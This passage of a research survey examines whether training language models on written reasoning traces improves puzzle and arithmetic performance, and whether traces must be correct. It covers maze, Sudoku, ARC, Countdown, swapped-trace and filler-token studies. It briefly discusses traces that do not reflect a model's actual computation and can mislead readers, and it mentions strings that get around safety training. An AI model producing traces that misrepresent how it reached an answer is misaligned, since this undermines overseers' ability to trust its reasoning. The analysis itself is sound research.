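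Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the benefit depends on the number of steps:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the puzzle's length, so that a 1,000-token puzzle gets about 10, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can carry out any procedure that reads the input once and keeps track of a fixed number of possible situations. The reshuffling puzzle is an example, since five people can occupy five houses in only 120 ways.
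- If it grows as some fixed power of the length, such as its square, the model can solve exactly those problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of a tractable problem.

Even the last group probably leaves out some pencil puzzles. Sudoku with no limit on grid size, for example, is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

Li, Liu and colleagues proved that with T written steps, a transformer can reproduce any logic circuit with T gates by writing the output of one gate at each step. This suggests that whether extra words help depends on their content. In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered immediately. On this account, the dots did not help because they stored no intermediate results.

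### Why steps can make a problem easier to learn

A network may be capable of solving a problem and still never learn to do so from examples. Wies and colleagues illustrate this with parity. The network receives a string of zeros and ones and must say whether half of the positions contain an odd or an even number of ones, without being told which positions count.

When four of eight digits are relevant, a learner that has identified three of the four positions still gets the answer right only half the time, because the missing digit is equally likely to flip the result or leave it unchanged. A learner that has identified none of the positions does just as well, so training has no partial progress to build on. A learner could try all 70 ways of choosing four positions from eight, but there are about 10^29 ways of choosing fifty from a hundred, which is too many to try.

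A trace breaks the problem into steps, first giving the parity of two relevant digits, then the parity of the other two, and then combining the results. Each step depends on only two earlier values, so the model can learn each one separately. Wies and colleagues proved that with such steps, the amount of training needed grows only polynomially with the length of the string. They extended the result to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn some of these problems from answers alone.

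The proof covers a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time, not a transformer. It also requires every step to be small, which is not true of many puzzle traces. An ARC-TGI trace gives the whole output grid in a single step, and the move lists in Pencil Puzzle Bench omit the reasoning behind each move.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that traces may also help a model solve unfamiliar problems. A model trained only on single-digit multiplication, multiplication by ten and addition could still solve 7 × 26, because the steps break it into four familiar problems. They assume that the method for breaking up the problem is available from the start, but a model facing a new puzzle usually has to work out the method for itself.

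### Why this does not prove that models use their steps as written

The results on serial computation concern what a transformer can do with the right weights. Fine-tuning on traces may produce different weights, with which the model reproduces the text of the traces but computes the answer in some other way. Wies and colleagues' result does cover training, but it guarantees only that the answers will be right, not that the network obtains them from the written steps.

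The proofs also don't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. In Li, Liu and colleagues' construction, each token must store the output of a gate, but any consistent code would work. A model that always wrote "true" for false and "false" for true would be just as powerful, but its trace would mislead readers.

On a small puzzle, the model may not need the written steps. It might settle on the answer first and then write the steps only because its training texts always contained them. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) looked for this in a model trained on traces for medical multiple-choice questions. Before writing any steps, the model gave an average probability of 0.64 to the option it eventually chose, compared with 0.75 before it was trained on the traces. It often favoured one option from the start, but the probability shifted considerably as it wrote, so the steps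 were not merely added to a settled answer.

If a model reliably solves a problem that is too long for it to solve without writing, the tokens it writes must help it reach the solution, though not necessarily in the way a reader would assume. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on the search records of a standard maze-solving algorithm. The models sometimes found a correct path after writing steps that the algorithm could not have taken.

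## Do traces work better than answers alone?

A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same puzzles for the same length of time, one on answers alone and the other on traces with answers, then compare how many new puzzles each solves. Hardly anyone has run this test with natural-language puzzle traces, and the closest attempts give mixed results. Training on steps has helped in number games and Sudoku, where the steps recorded a search or a sensible order of deductions. Training on explanations in ordinary sentences has worked less well, and in two experiments models did much worse after it.

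### Better steps, same answers

Li and colleagues came closest to the fair test with PuzzleWorld, their puzzlehunt collection. They fine-tuned two copies of InternVL3, an eight-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text, on the same 80% of the puzzles. They trained one copy on the reference traces and the other on the final answers alone, with three passes through the puzzles for each. The first copy had more text to train on, because a trace averages about 120 words and an answer is a word or a short phrase.

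| Version of InternVL3 | Answers right | Stepwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76% | 4.78% |
| Trained on answers only | 0.00% | 2.96% |
| Trained on traces | 0.76% | 11.00% |

Stepwise accuracy measures how far a model gets along the reference trace. GPT-4o compares the model's solution with the reference and finds the last reference step that the model completed. If that is the second of eight steps, the model scores 25%.

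Trace training more than doubled this score, and answer-only training lowered it. The answer scores are much less informative because the original model and the trace-trained model each solved one of about 132 test puzzles (0.76%), and the answer-trained model solved none.

The model could have improved at solving puzzles without changing the answer score, though it may only have learned to write more convincing steps. Suppose every puzzle has five equally hard steps and one mistake ends the attempt. A stepwise accuracy of 4.78% then means that the model gets each step right about 19% of the time, and 11% means about 36%. The chance of getting all five right rises from 0.03% to 0.6%, or less than one extra solved puzzle in 132.

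There are other reasons to doubt the stepwise gain. A model trained only on answers may stop writing out its steps, so GPT-4o has nothing to credit even if the model could have worked out some of the steps. A model trained on traces learns to write in the reference's format, one operation followed by its result, which may make its steps easier for GPT-4o to match. When Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on 20 puzzles, they differed by 8.3 points on average, more than the 6.2 points that trace training added. Averaging over 132 puzzles removes most of the random error but not any bias towards familiar phrasing.

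Other results on PuzzleWorld confirm that a model can have a high stepwise score and still solve few puzzles. People with no puzzlehunt experience solved 13.9% of the puzzles they tried, with a stepwise accuracy of 23.1%. QVQ-72B, a larger open model, had a stepwise accuracy of 30.2% but solved only 1.4%. So although the trace-trained InternVL3's text matched more of the reference solutions, it remains unclear whether the model was any closer to solving the puzzles. A better test would have used easier puzzles that the original model could solve perhaps a third of the time.

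Li and colleagues also tested whether training on PuzzleWorld traces helps with other tasks. The other tasks were rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters stand for a phrase, and four types of question from MathVista, a collection of mathematics and reasoning questions about images.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rebus puzzles | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Visual question answering | 32.40% | 39.11% |
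| Geometry | 65.87% | 66.35% |
| Textbook questions | 63.92% | 60.13% |
| Mathematical word problems | 62.37% | 59.14% |

Li and colleagues conclude that PuzzleWorld teaches general-purpose reasoning skills and attribute the two declines to questions that depend on outside knowledge. The results support this only weakly. The MathVista percentages exactly fit the category sizes of its standard 1,000-question test. If they used that test, the model got 12 more visual questions right, one more geometry question, six fewer textbook questions and six fewer word problems. Its total across the four categories rose from 412 to 413 out of 731.

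This experiment also had no answer-only version, so the gains could come from practice with puzzle images rather than from the traces. It is unclear which model was trained, because the results are reported for InternVL3, but the training description is for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and includes a heavier training run that changed all the weights.

### Traces in the prompt

Lehmann and colleagues proposed using ARC-TGI's traces for both training and diagnosis. They fine-tuned three models on ARC-TGI puzzles but did not compare training with and without the traces. Nishat and colleagues made such a comparison, but they gave the models traces as input instead of training them to write traces. They fine-tuned three small models to read a puzzle's example grids and produce either the output grid or a Python program that generates it. In a second version, they added the puzzle's natural-language description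 and trace to the prompt.

| Model | Grid, no trace | Grid, with trace | Program, no trace | Program, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.3% | 42.7% | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 33.7% | 32.6% | 59.0% | 59.2% |
| T5Gemma | 0.0% | 15.6% | 16.1% | 12.6% |

The researchers kept the number of passes through the training data fixed for each model, but tuned two other training settings for each format. They did not repeat runs with different random seeds, so differences of about a point mean little. The ten-point drop in Qwen3-1.7B's program writing is less likely to be due to chance.

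T5Gemma's improvement from 0.0% to 15.6% with traces is weaker evidence for them than it looks, because the 0.0% probably reflects a training run that went wrong. In another of the team's experiments, the same model got 21.1% of output grids right without traces, which is higher than the 15.6% it reached with them.

These results are surprising because an ARC-TGI trace states the rule that the model would otherwise have to infer from the examples. One explanation is that the models had already learned the rules, since the test puzzles came from task families they had seen in training. Another is that they had more trouble applying a rule to the cells than finding it, and the trace doesn't help them apply it. Longer prompts didn't hurt every model. When Nishat and colleagues gave the models four example pairs instead of one, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 51.9%, and the Qwen1.5 model's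 from 20.1% to 30.6%. T5Gemma's fell from 43.6% to 23.4%, so length may have hurt that model.

### A reasoning model trained on its own traces

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, tried both answers and traces on a much stronger model. They wanted open models to solve ARC-AGI-2 tasks within the contest's limit of twelve hours on four modest GPUs. One of their models, Qwen3.8-27B, normally writes tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

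The model first trained on answers alone. With its reasoning switched off, it learned to output the grid immediately from 37,201 examples, most of them synthetic. It then scored 2.08% on 120 hidden tasks, compared with 1.5% for the original model with its reasoning off. After further training on 1,147 official tasks, it was tested on five of them and solved none of their nine test inputs.

Nguyen and Trinh concluded that the training targets must include the reasoning. However, their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the targets, because the model also had to answer without writing out its reasoning. With reasoning on and no fine-tuning, it scored 26.81%, so most of the difference between 2.08% and 26.81% comes from whether the model reasons in writing while solving a puzzle, not from what it was trained on.

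The traces used for training came from the original model's attempts at the labelled tasks. As in STaR, only traces that ended in the right grid were kept. Traces that ran out of tokens, repeated themselves or contained phrases such as "best guess" were also removed, leaving 1,036 traces with a median length of about 12,000 tokens.

In the fairest comparison, the original model and the trace-trained model each made one attempt at 172 public test inputs, with the same limit of 64,000 reasoning tokens. The trace-trained model solved 63 and the original solved 57. The trace-trained model solved 29 that the original missed, and the original solved 23 that the trace-trained model missed. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. With slightly more random sampling, two runs of the original model solved 59 and 64. On 90 inputs from tasks whose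 correct traces were in the training data, each model solved 46.

A thousand correct traces made no measurable difference, even on familiar tasks, probably because the model had written the traces itself. It already assigned high probabilities to most of their tokens, so training on them could change little.

Nguyen and Trinh's final system with this model scored 44.03% on the hidden tasks, slightly above the 42.4% that ARC Prize measured for the original model without the time limit. Their first run with the trace-trained model had scored 28.19%, so most of the increase came from how they ran it:

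- The system started a long first attempt at every puzzle before it began any second attempts, so fewer puzzles went unanswered.
- When an attempt reached its token limit, the system made the model answer within the same request, which saved the time needed to reread the whole trace.
- After each answer, the model wrote its rule as a Python program. The system tested the program on the puzzle's examples and preferred its output if it reproduced them all.

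The system scored 33.61% without these programs and 37.22% in the next version, which included them. The researchers' best overall result, 56.67%, came from another model, which they had not fine-tuned.

Other traces hurt performance. In one training set, Nguyen and Trinh mixed 769 of the model's own traces with 1,284 explanations of puzzle rules, most of them filled in from templates like those in ARC-TGI. The resulting model solved 9 of the 172 inputs, while the model trained only on its own traces solved 37. It began 149 of its 172 attempts with "Solution summary", and all 149 failed. Nguyen and Trinh suggest that explanations written with knowledge of the answer taught the model to announce a rule without looking for one. This is not certain, because the two training sets also differed in size and maximum trace length.

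Correct traces from other models were a problem too. Nguyen and Trinh added 452 of them to a later training set, along with more of the model's own traces. The new model scored 29.03% in the same system that had previously scored 44.03%. They did not test why the score fell. The borrowed traces may have been too different from the model's own way of reasoning, or the new model may have needed more tokens than the system allowed. They had also tried giving another model the correct answer as a hint, as Zelikman and colleagues did. It solved 8 of 16 inputs that earlier attempts had failed to solve, but all eight traces mentioned the hint.

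### Explanations, mistakes and the order of steps

In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) used 4×4 Sudoku, which is small enough for a program to check every step, to separate the grids in a trace from the explanations. Their basic training examples fill in one cell at a time and show the whole grid at every step. For a second version, they asked a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to add a short explanation to each step. They checked the grids but not the explanations.

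They also trained models on mistakes. After learning from correct solutions, a model attempts puzzles by itself while a checker detects illegal states. When an attempt fails, the model is trained to write an instruction to return to the last good step, with a reason. In the three-house puzzle, a model that began with Ana in house 1 would learn to go back to the point before it placed her. The software then deletes the failed branch from the text and leaves a short summary, so the model is less likely to try that branch again.

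All the models started as Qwen3-4B, and the sets with and without explanations contained the same number of puzzles. The expert puzzles start with fewer digits filled in.

| Training examples | Mixed puzzles solved | Expert puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | 65% | 48% |
| Correct grids with explanations | 31% | 20% |
| Grids, including failed attempts | 82% | 66% |
| Grids with explanations, including failed attempts | 58% | 34% |

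Adding explanations roughly halved the score when the model trained only on correct solutions. Even the basic examples contain every intermediate grid, so this result doesn't compare traces with answers alone. It shows that adding explanations can hurt when the steps are already there. Beresnev and colleagues had hoped that explanations would give the model more room to think, but they put each explanation after the grid it explains, so the model had to choose a digit before writing the reason for it, much as in answer-first training. Unchecked errors in the explanations may also have hurt, and the extra words accounted for part of the training loss.

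Training on failed attempts helped both with and without explanations, but it also gave the model more examples and more rounds of practice. To see how much the examples alone contributed, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B once on everything they had collected. It solved 69% of the mixed puzzles and 56% of the expert ones. Much of the gain on mixed puzzles therefore depended on the repeated rounds.

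The effect was largest on a maze-like task in which the model is shown only the exits from its current position. Qwen3-0.6B solved 3.8% of these mazes after training on correct paths and 76.5% after training that included failed attempts. The model can't avoid dead ends by looking ahead, so it has to be able to leave them. In Blocksworld, a task about restacking blocks, the paper's detailed results show an increase from 29% to 50%, but its abstract gives a gain of 13 points.

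*Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) found that messy searches can be better training material than clean solutions. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues used Countdown, a game in which players combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, a player might try 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 and then find 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. The researchers trained one language model on the best solutions to 500,000 problems and another on records of a program's search for solutions, including its dead ends. The second model did better, even though only 285,000 of the search records reached the target. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, gives the improvement as 25%.

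Both models learned from written steps on the same problems, and the experiment varied whether those steps included failed attempts, so it doesn't compare traces with answers either. A drawback of search records is that they can be far longer than solutions. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a compromise, in which the steps of the best solution serve as intermediate goals while the model generates its own search. Fine-tuning on the resulting records further improved results on Countdown.

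For ordinary Sudoku, the order of the steps can matter even when they contain no explanation. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024), by Shah and colleagues, trained a model to fill in cells in the order that a solver program had deduced them, which worked much better than training without that order. The finished grid is the same whatever order the cells are filled in, so the benefit came from the sequence. A model that has to start at the top left may need to guess a digit that depends on most of the grid, whereas the solver starts with cells that the given digits already determine.

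With the solver's order, the model solved about 95% of 18,000 test puzzles. Shah and colleagues also found that the network had come to encode which digits were still possible for a cell. The move lists in Pencil Puzzle Bench may not help in the same way, because their order doesn't follow a deduction.

### Solvers that write no explanations

Shah and colleagues' model did about as well as a recurrent relational network, an earlier neural network built for Sudoku. The earlier network repeatedly passes information between cells that share a row, column or box and updates its estimate of each cell's digit, without writing any text.

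Small networks of this general kind have also done well on ARC. Chollet and colleagues gave the top paper award in their 2025 contest to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters. It keeps a draft of the answer and a separate block of numbers for its working. In each round, it updates the working several times using the puzzle, the draft and the working itself, then uses the updated working to improve the draft. It outputs the grid after up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, another prizewinner, has 76,000 parameters. It starts with random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks.

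Nguyen and Trinh also had success with answer-only training. Alongside Qwen3.8-27B, they used a four-billion-parameter model from NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest. NVARC had cut the model's vocabulary to 16 tokens, ten of them colours, so it can't write an explanation. The model was trained on 3.26 million puzzle samples, and it trains again on rearranged copies of each new puzzle's examples before answering. It averaged 28.96% on the hidden tasks. Further training on official tasks, with only grids as targets, raised this to 31.72%, and changes to how the system used its processors raised it to 33.06%. When the researchers removed the training on each new puzzle and the search over candidate answers, and had Qwen3.8-27B choose between samples from the original NVARC model, the score was only 10.42%.

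Answer-only training can therefore work on ARC-AGI-2. It worked with a model designed to produce grids, although it failed with a large model that normally reasons in writing. The results are also compatible with the theory that hard puzzles need many steps of computation. A recursive network gets those steps by repeatedly updating its working, and the NVARC system gets additional computation from training and searching on each puzzle. Written language is another way to provide intermediate steps, with the advantage that people can read them.

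### When traces have helped

The clearest gains came when one step produced something the model needed for the next. In Shah and colleagues' Sudoku order, a digit narrows the choices for later cells, and in Countdown, a partial sum is used in the next calculation. By contrast, the explanations in the 4×4 Sudoku came too late to influence the digits they described, and an ARC-TGI trace states the rule without showing how to apply it to each cell.

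Traces also worked better when they showed the solver's reasoning before the answer was known. A Countdown search record includes the program's wrong turns and how it responded to them. The rule explanations that Nguyen and Trinh added began with the conclusion, and the model trained on them did the same. PuzzleWorld's official solutions have a milder form of this weakness because they leave out false starts.

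To benefit from traces, a model also needs room to improve. Training on successful traces did little for Qwen3.8-27B, which could already write them, while Qwen3-0.6B gained a great deal from traces that showed how to leave a dead end. But if the puzzles are too hard, as PuzzleWorld's were for InternVL3, a model's steps may improve without producing more correct answers.

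## Do the traces have to be correct?

In the last section, traces helped most when a model could use one step to work out the next. If that is why they help, swapped traces should be useless. Researchers make these by shuffling traces between puzzles while leaving the answers in place. After a swap, the three-house puzzle might come with four steps about where Dee, Eli and Flo live, followed by its own answer, "Cy 1, Ana 2, Ben 3".

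Valmeekam and colleagues found that models trained to solve mazes on swapped traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and sometimes much better. Other experiments, with arithmetic problems and ordinary English, suggest that this does not hold for every kind of problem.

### Mazes and a trace checker

Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The model reads the positions of the start, the goal and the walls, and must write a path from start to goal. Any path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall counts as correct, even if a shorter one exists.

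The reference traces come from A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. It scores each open cell by adding the steps taken to reach it and the steps that would remain if there were no walls. A cell five steps from the start, with the goal three columns and four rows away, scores 5 + 7 = 12. A* takes the open cell with the lowest score, adds its free neighbours to the open list, moves the cell to the closed list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Each time it adds a cell to either list, the program prints a line with the cell's coordinates and both step counts.

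Because A* follows exact rules, another program can replay a model-written trace and check every line. It rejects the whole trace if it finds a single error, such as the model opening a cell inside a wall, closing a cell it never opened, or writing a path that differs from the one its search found.

The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started from random weights, with no earlier training on mazes or English. Each trained on 500,000 mazes of one type. Wilson mazes, named after the algorithm that generates them, have no loops. Random-wall mazes, modelled on an earlier project called Searchformer, have walls in 30% to 50% of their cells and can contain loops. The tests, of 1,000 mazes each, also included types absent from the training data. Among these, DFS mazes have no loops and many long corridors, and Drunkard mazes are open caves carved by a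 random walk.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | DFS | Drunkard | Random-wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None, answers only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random-wall | Correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random-wall | Swapped | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

None of the traces from the swapped-trace models passed the checker. They described searches of other mazes, so they typically began in the wrong place or went through walls. The models still went on to write correct paths.

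For models trained on Wilson mazes, both kinds of trace raised accuracy far above the 10.0% reached with answers alone. This matters more than the gap between 79.9% and 83.3%, which is too small to mean much because it compares one training run of each kind. For models trained on random-wall mazes, the advantage of swapped traces is too large to be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the training from different random weights, the Drunkard scores were 66.3% with correct traces and 87.8% with swapped ones. But they report no answer-only model for this type of maze, so it is unclear how much the swapped traces contributed to those high scores.

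Correct traces may also have done badly here because A* is hard to imitate. Across all the tests, 31% of the responses from the correct-trace model trained on random-wall mazes contained malformed lines, compared with 4% from its swapped-trace counterpart. Some models reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a valid path. A model that relies on its own search has to get a long series of lines right. Swapped traces could have done better partly because a model that writes out a search of some other maze isn't harmed when that search fails.

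### When only some traces are swapped

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with different shares of swapped traces. Accuracy was high when every trace was correct, and fell to 64.7% with a quarter of them swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. With every trace swapped, it was at least as high as with none swapped. The share of correct paths that came with a valid trace fell steadily to zero as more traces were swapped.

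The researchers conclude that traces need to be consistent but not correct. They argue that if meaning mattered, accuracy should have kept falling as more traces lost their connection to the maze.

A simpler explanation for the dip in the curve is that a model trained on an even mix of correct and swapped traces gets too little practice at either of two methods. A model trained only on correct traces can learn to search the maze and read the path off the search. A model trained only on swapped traces can learn to ignore the trace and find the path from the maze itself. With half the traces swapped, the model has to learn both methods, with only 25,000 examples of each. If this explanation is right, a model that has learned to use correct traces still depends on their meaning.

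### The same test on a pretrained model

These models had not been trained on any English, and their traces were strings of coordinates and costs. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. They used a template to rewrite the traces as English sentences, such as one describing the addition of a node with certain coordinates to the open list.

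On DFS mazes, the model scored 99.3% after training on correct traces and 76.6% after training on swapped ones. On Drunkard mazes, it scored 53.4% and 38.1%. It also scored higher with correct traces on the other three maze types, although on two of them it scored at least 98% either way.

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with their main findings, because swapped traces still produced a large improvement over the untrained model, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. However, the model trained on answers alone outscored the swapped-trace model on all three maze types, with 99.7% on Wilson, 78.2% on DFS and 61.5% on Drunkard mazes, so there is no sign that swapped traces helped this model. Compared with answers alone, correct traces helped a great deal on DFS mazes but lowered the Drunkard score by eight points.

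The researchers acknowledge that Qwen3-8B may have been trained on mazes originally and needed only to learn the answer format. Its 99.7% score also shows that a transformer can solve Wilson mazes without writing out a search, although it can still do some intermediate computation as it writes the path one cell at a time.

### Could the words just be filler?

A swapped trace contains no information about the maze the model is solving, so something else must explain why the small models did so much better with them than with answers alone. The extra tokens may give a model more computation, since later positions can use the results of earlier calculations even if the visible words are meaningless. Or practice at writing searches of other mazes may teach a model general facts, such as which cells are neighbours. Training on rows of dots instead of traces would help to separate these explanations,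 but Valmeekam and colleagues did not try it.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tried dots on a different problem. Given a list of short digit strings, their model has to determine whether any three have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 12, 45 and 53 qualify because 1 + 4 + 5 and 2 + 5 + 3 both equal 10. A small transformer that had to answer immediately did poorly on long lists, even with five times as much training. With a row of dots before the answer, the same kind of model was right every time.

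The dots help because this problem splits into independent parts that can be computed at the same time. At each dot, the model can add a different pair of strings in one layer and look for a third string to match in the next. Dots cannot help in the same way when each step needs the result of the one before. Pfau and colleagues show that even with a long row of dots, a transformer can solve only highly parallel problems.

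Learning to use the dots was also difficult. The training data had to include real traces that broke the problem into independent sums. When the traces were more like human reasoning, with later steps depending on earlier ones, the model did not learn to use dots. This counts against the filler explanation of the maze results, since the training data for the swapped-trace models contained no correct traces.

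Large pretrained models can use filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. The gains were smaller on some tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

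Brauer and colleagues could also read many of the intermediate values from the model's internal activity at the dots. When they replaced that activity with activity recorded on a different system of equations, the answer to the other system typically rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model was therefore using what it had computed at the dots. However, on a task that required one fact and one addition, filler made of scrambled numbers or letters raised accuracy about 10 points less than orderly sequences did. If even scrambled numbers distract the model, a long description of the wrong puzzle could distract it more.

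### Arithmetic that needs its steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the maze study by some of the same researchers, tested swapped traces on problems in which each step depends on earlier ones. The problems came from iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems. For example, a simple problem might state that each crate holds 4 boxes, and that each box holds 3 more pens than a crate holds boxes. To find the number of pens in a crate, a solver works out that a box holds 7 pens and multiplies 7 by 4. All answers are remainders after division by 23, so 28 becomes 5. The program tracks which quantities each step should use, so it can check a whole trace.

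The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations | 10 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Correct, but with the first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 95.4% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
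| None, answers only | 87.6% | 58.2% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 36.6% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

The swapped-trace model's overall score of 81.7% is high partly because nearly half of the problems need four operations or fewer, and the model can solve those without written steps. It solved 36.6% of the problems that need 10 operations, compared with 100% for the model trained on correct traces. The swapped-trace model also did worse than the model that wrote no trace, so the extra tokens did not help as filler here.

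Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mazes gave a different result because a new type of maze changes the layout of a fixed-size grid, whereas a longer arithmetic problem needs more calculations in sequence. This fits the theory that written steps matter most for long serial calculations.

The scrambled traces show that a trace can be useful without being valid. The researchers scrambled all the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace. The model learned to write a scrambled block followed by normal sentences, and none of its traces passed the checker. Yet with the first 30% of sentences scrambled, it solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model with no trace. With only the first 10% scrambled, it did as well as the model trained on clean traces. The scrambled block still contained names and values from the right problem, and the later sentences were intact, so relevance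 to the problem mattered more here than whether a reader could follow every line.

Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes gave a right answer after an invalid trace. The trace was invalid for 0.5% of its right answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23, more operations than it had seen in training. Sometimes it used the wrong quantity, which happened to have the same value as the right one. In other cases, it made a mistake and later multiplied the result by zero.

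### Wrong traces in ordinary language

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on questions about a supplied text. One question asks where a man worked while he was also employed at a certain university. A correct trace names the type of question (here, overlapping dates) and quotes the sentence that answers it. To make the wrong traces, the researchers substituted another type and an irrelevant sentence but kept the right answer.

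| Question set | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping dates) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (short stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
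| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Wrong traces beat correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and lost in four. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that where wrong traces did well, the models had learned the layout of a trace and ignored its meaning. But correct traces clearly beat answers alone in only one comparison and lost to them in five, so in most comparisons there was no clear benefit for wrong traces to remove. Many of these questions require finding a sentence or two in a text, so a model may have little need to write out its working.

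Even after training on wrong traces, the models sometimes wrote correct ones. On CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B quoted the right sentence 74% of the time after training on wrong traces, compared with 79% after training on correct ones. Its answers may have remained accurate partly because its traces still pointed to the right evidence.

Correct traces do help with long mathematical reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took 4,618 correct traces written by a reasoning model, damaged them in various ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

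| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Leading to wrong answers (a separate set of traces) | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled within each trace | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Differences of two or three points may not mean much, because one of the tests has only 30 questions, so a single question changes the average by 0.8 points. The larger differences are clear. The model kept more than half of its improvement when 70% of the digits in the traces were changed, which can produce nonsense such as "1 + 1 = 3". Shuffling the steps removed the whole improvement, even though every step still concerned the right problem.

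Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps does not. A model of this size can already do arithmetic, so it may need the traces mainly to learn when to try another approach or check a result. Wrong digits needn't interfere with that. After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its responses with words like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although it had nothing to reconsider yet.

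Their summary is too broad, however. Performance collapsed when every digit was random, so some of the content has to be right. Training on steps taken from other problems, the closest match in this study to swapped traces, also left the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. The match is imperfect because these traces combined steps from several problems, while a swapped maze trace is a complete and orderly search of one other maze. The incoherence of the combined steps may have hurt performance as well as their irrelevance.

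### Should anyone call it thinking?

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the maze study, uses that study to argue that a model's intermediate text should be called "intermediate tokens" or a "derivational trace" rather than "reasoning" or "thinking". Among other things, it criticizes the "aha moment" in DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, where DeepSeek's researchers treated the word "aha" in a trace as a sign of sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that people write "aha" when they have an insight, and a model trained on human text may just be reproducing the habit.

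They accept that the tokens improve answers and that some traces may be meaningful to a reader, but they claim that traces don't have to be meaningful to work. They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. Such an addition could be gibberish to people, like some of the strings that get around a model's safety training.

They also worry about misplaced trust. In a study they describe, people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers. Traces that are good for training can also be hard to read. Bhambri and colleagues found that training on R1's long traces produced the most accurate models in most of their comparisons, but readers rated them the hardest to follow of four kinds of trace.

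The evidence is more mixed than the position paper suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' result with altered digits as support, but omit their finding that steps from other problems did damage. They also report that wrong traces outperformed correct ones in question answering, but this happened in fewer than half of the comparisons. The arithmetic study, which Kambhampati co-wrote, concludes that the meaning of a trace matters when a model has to solve longer problems than it trained on.

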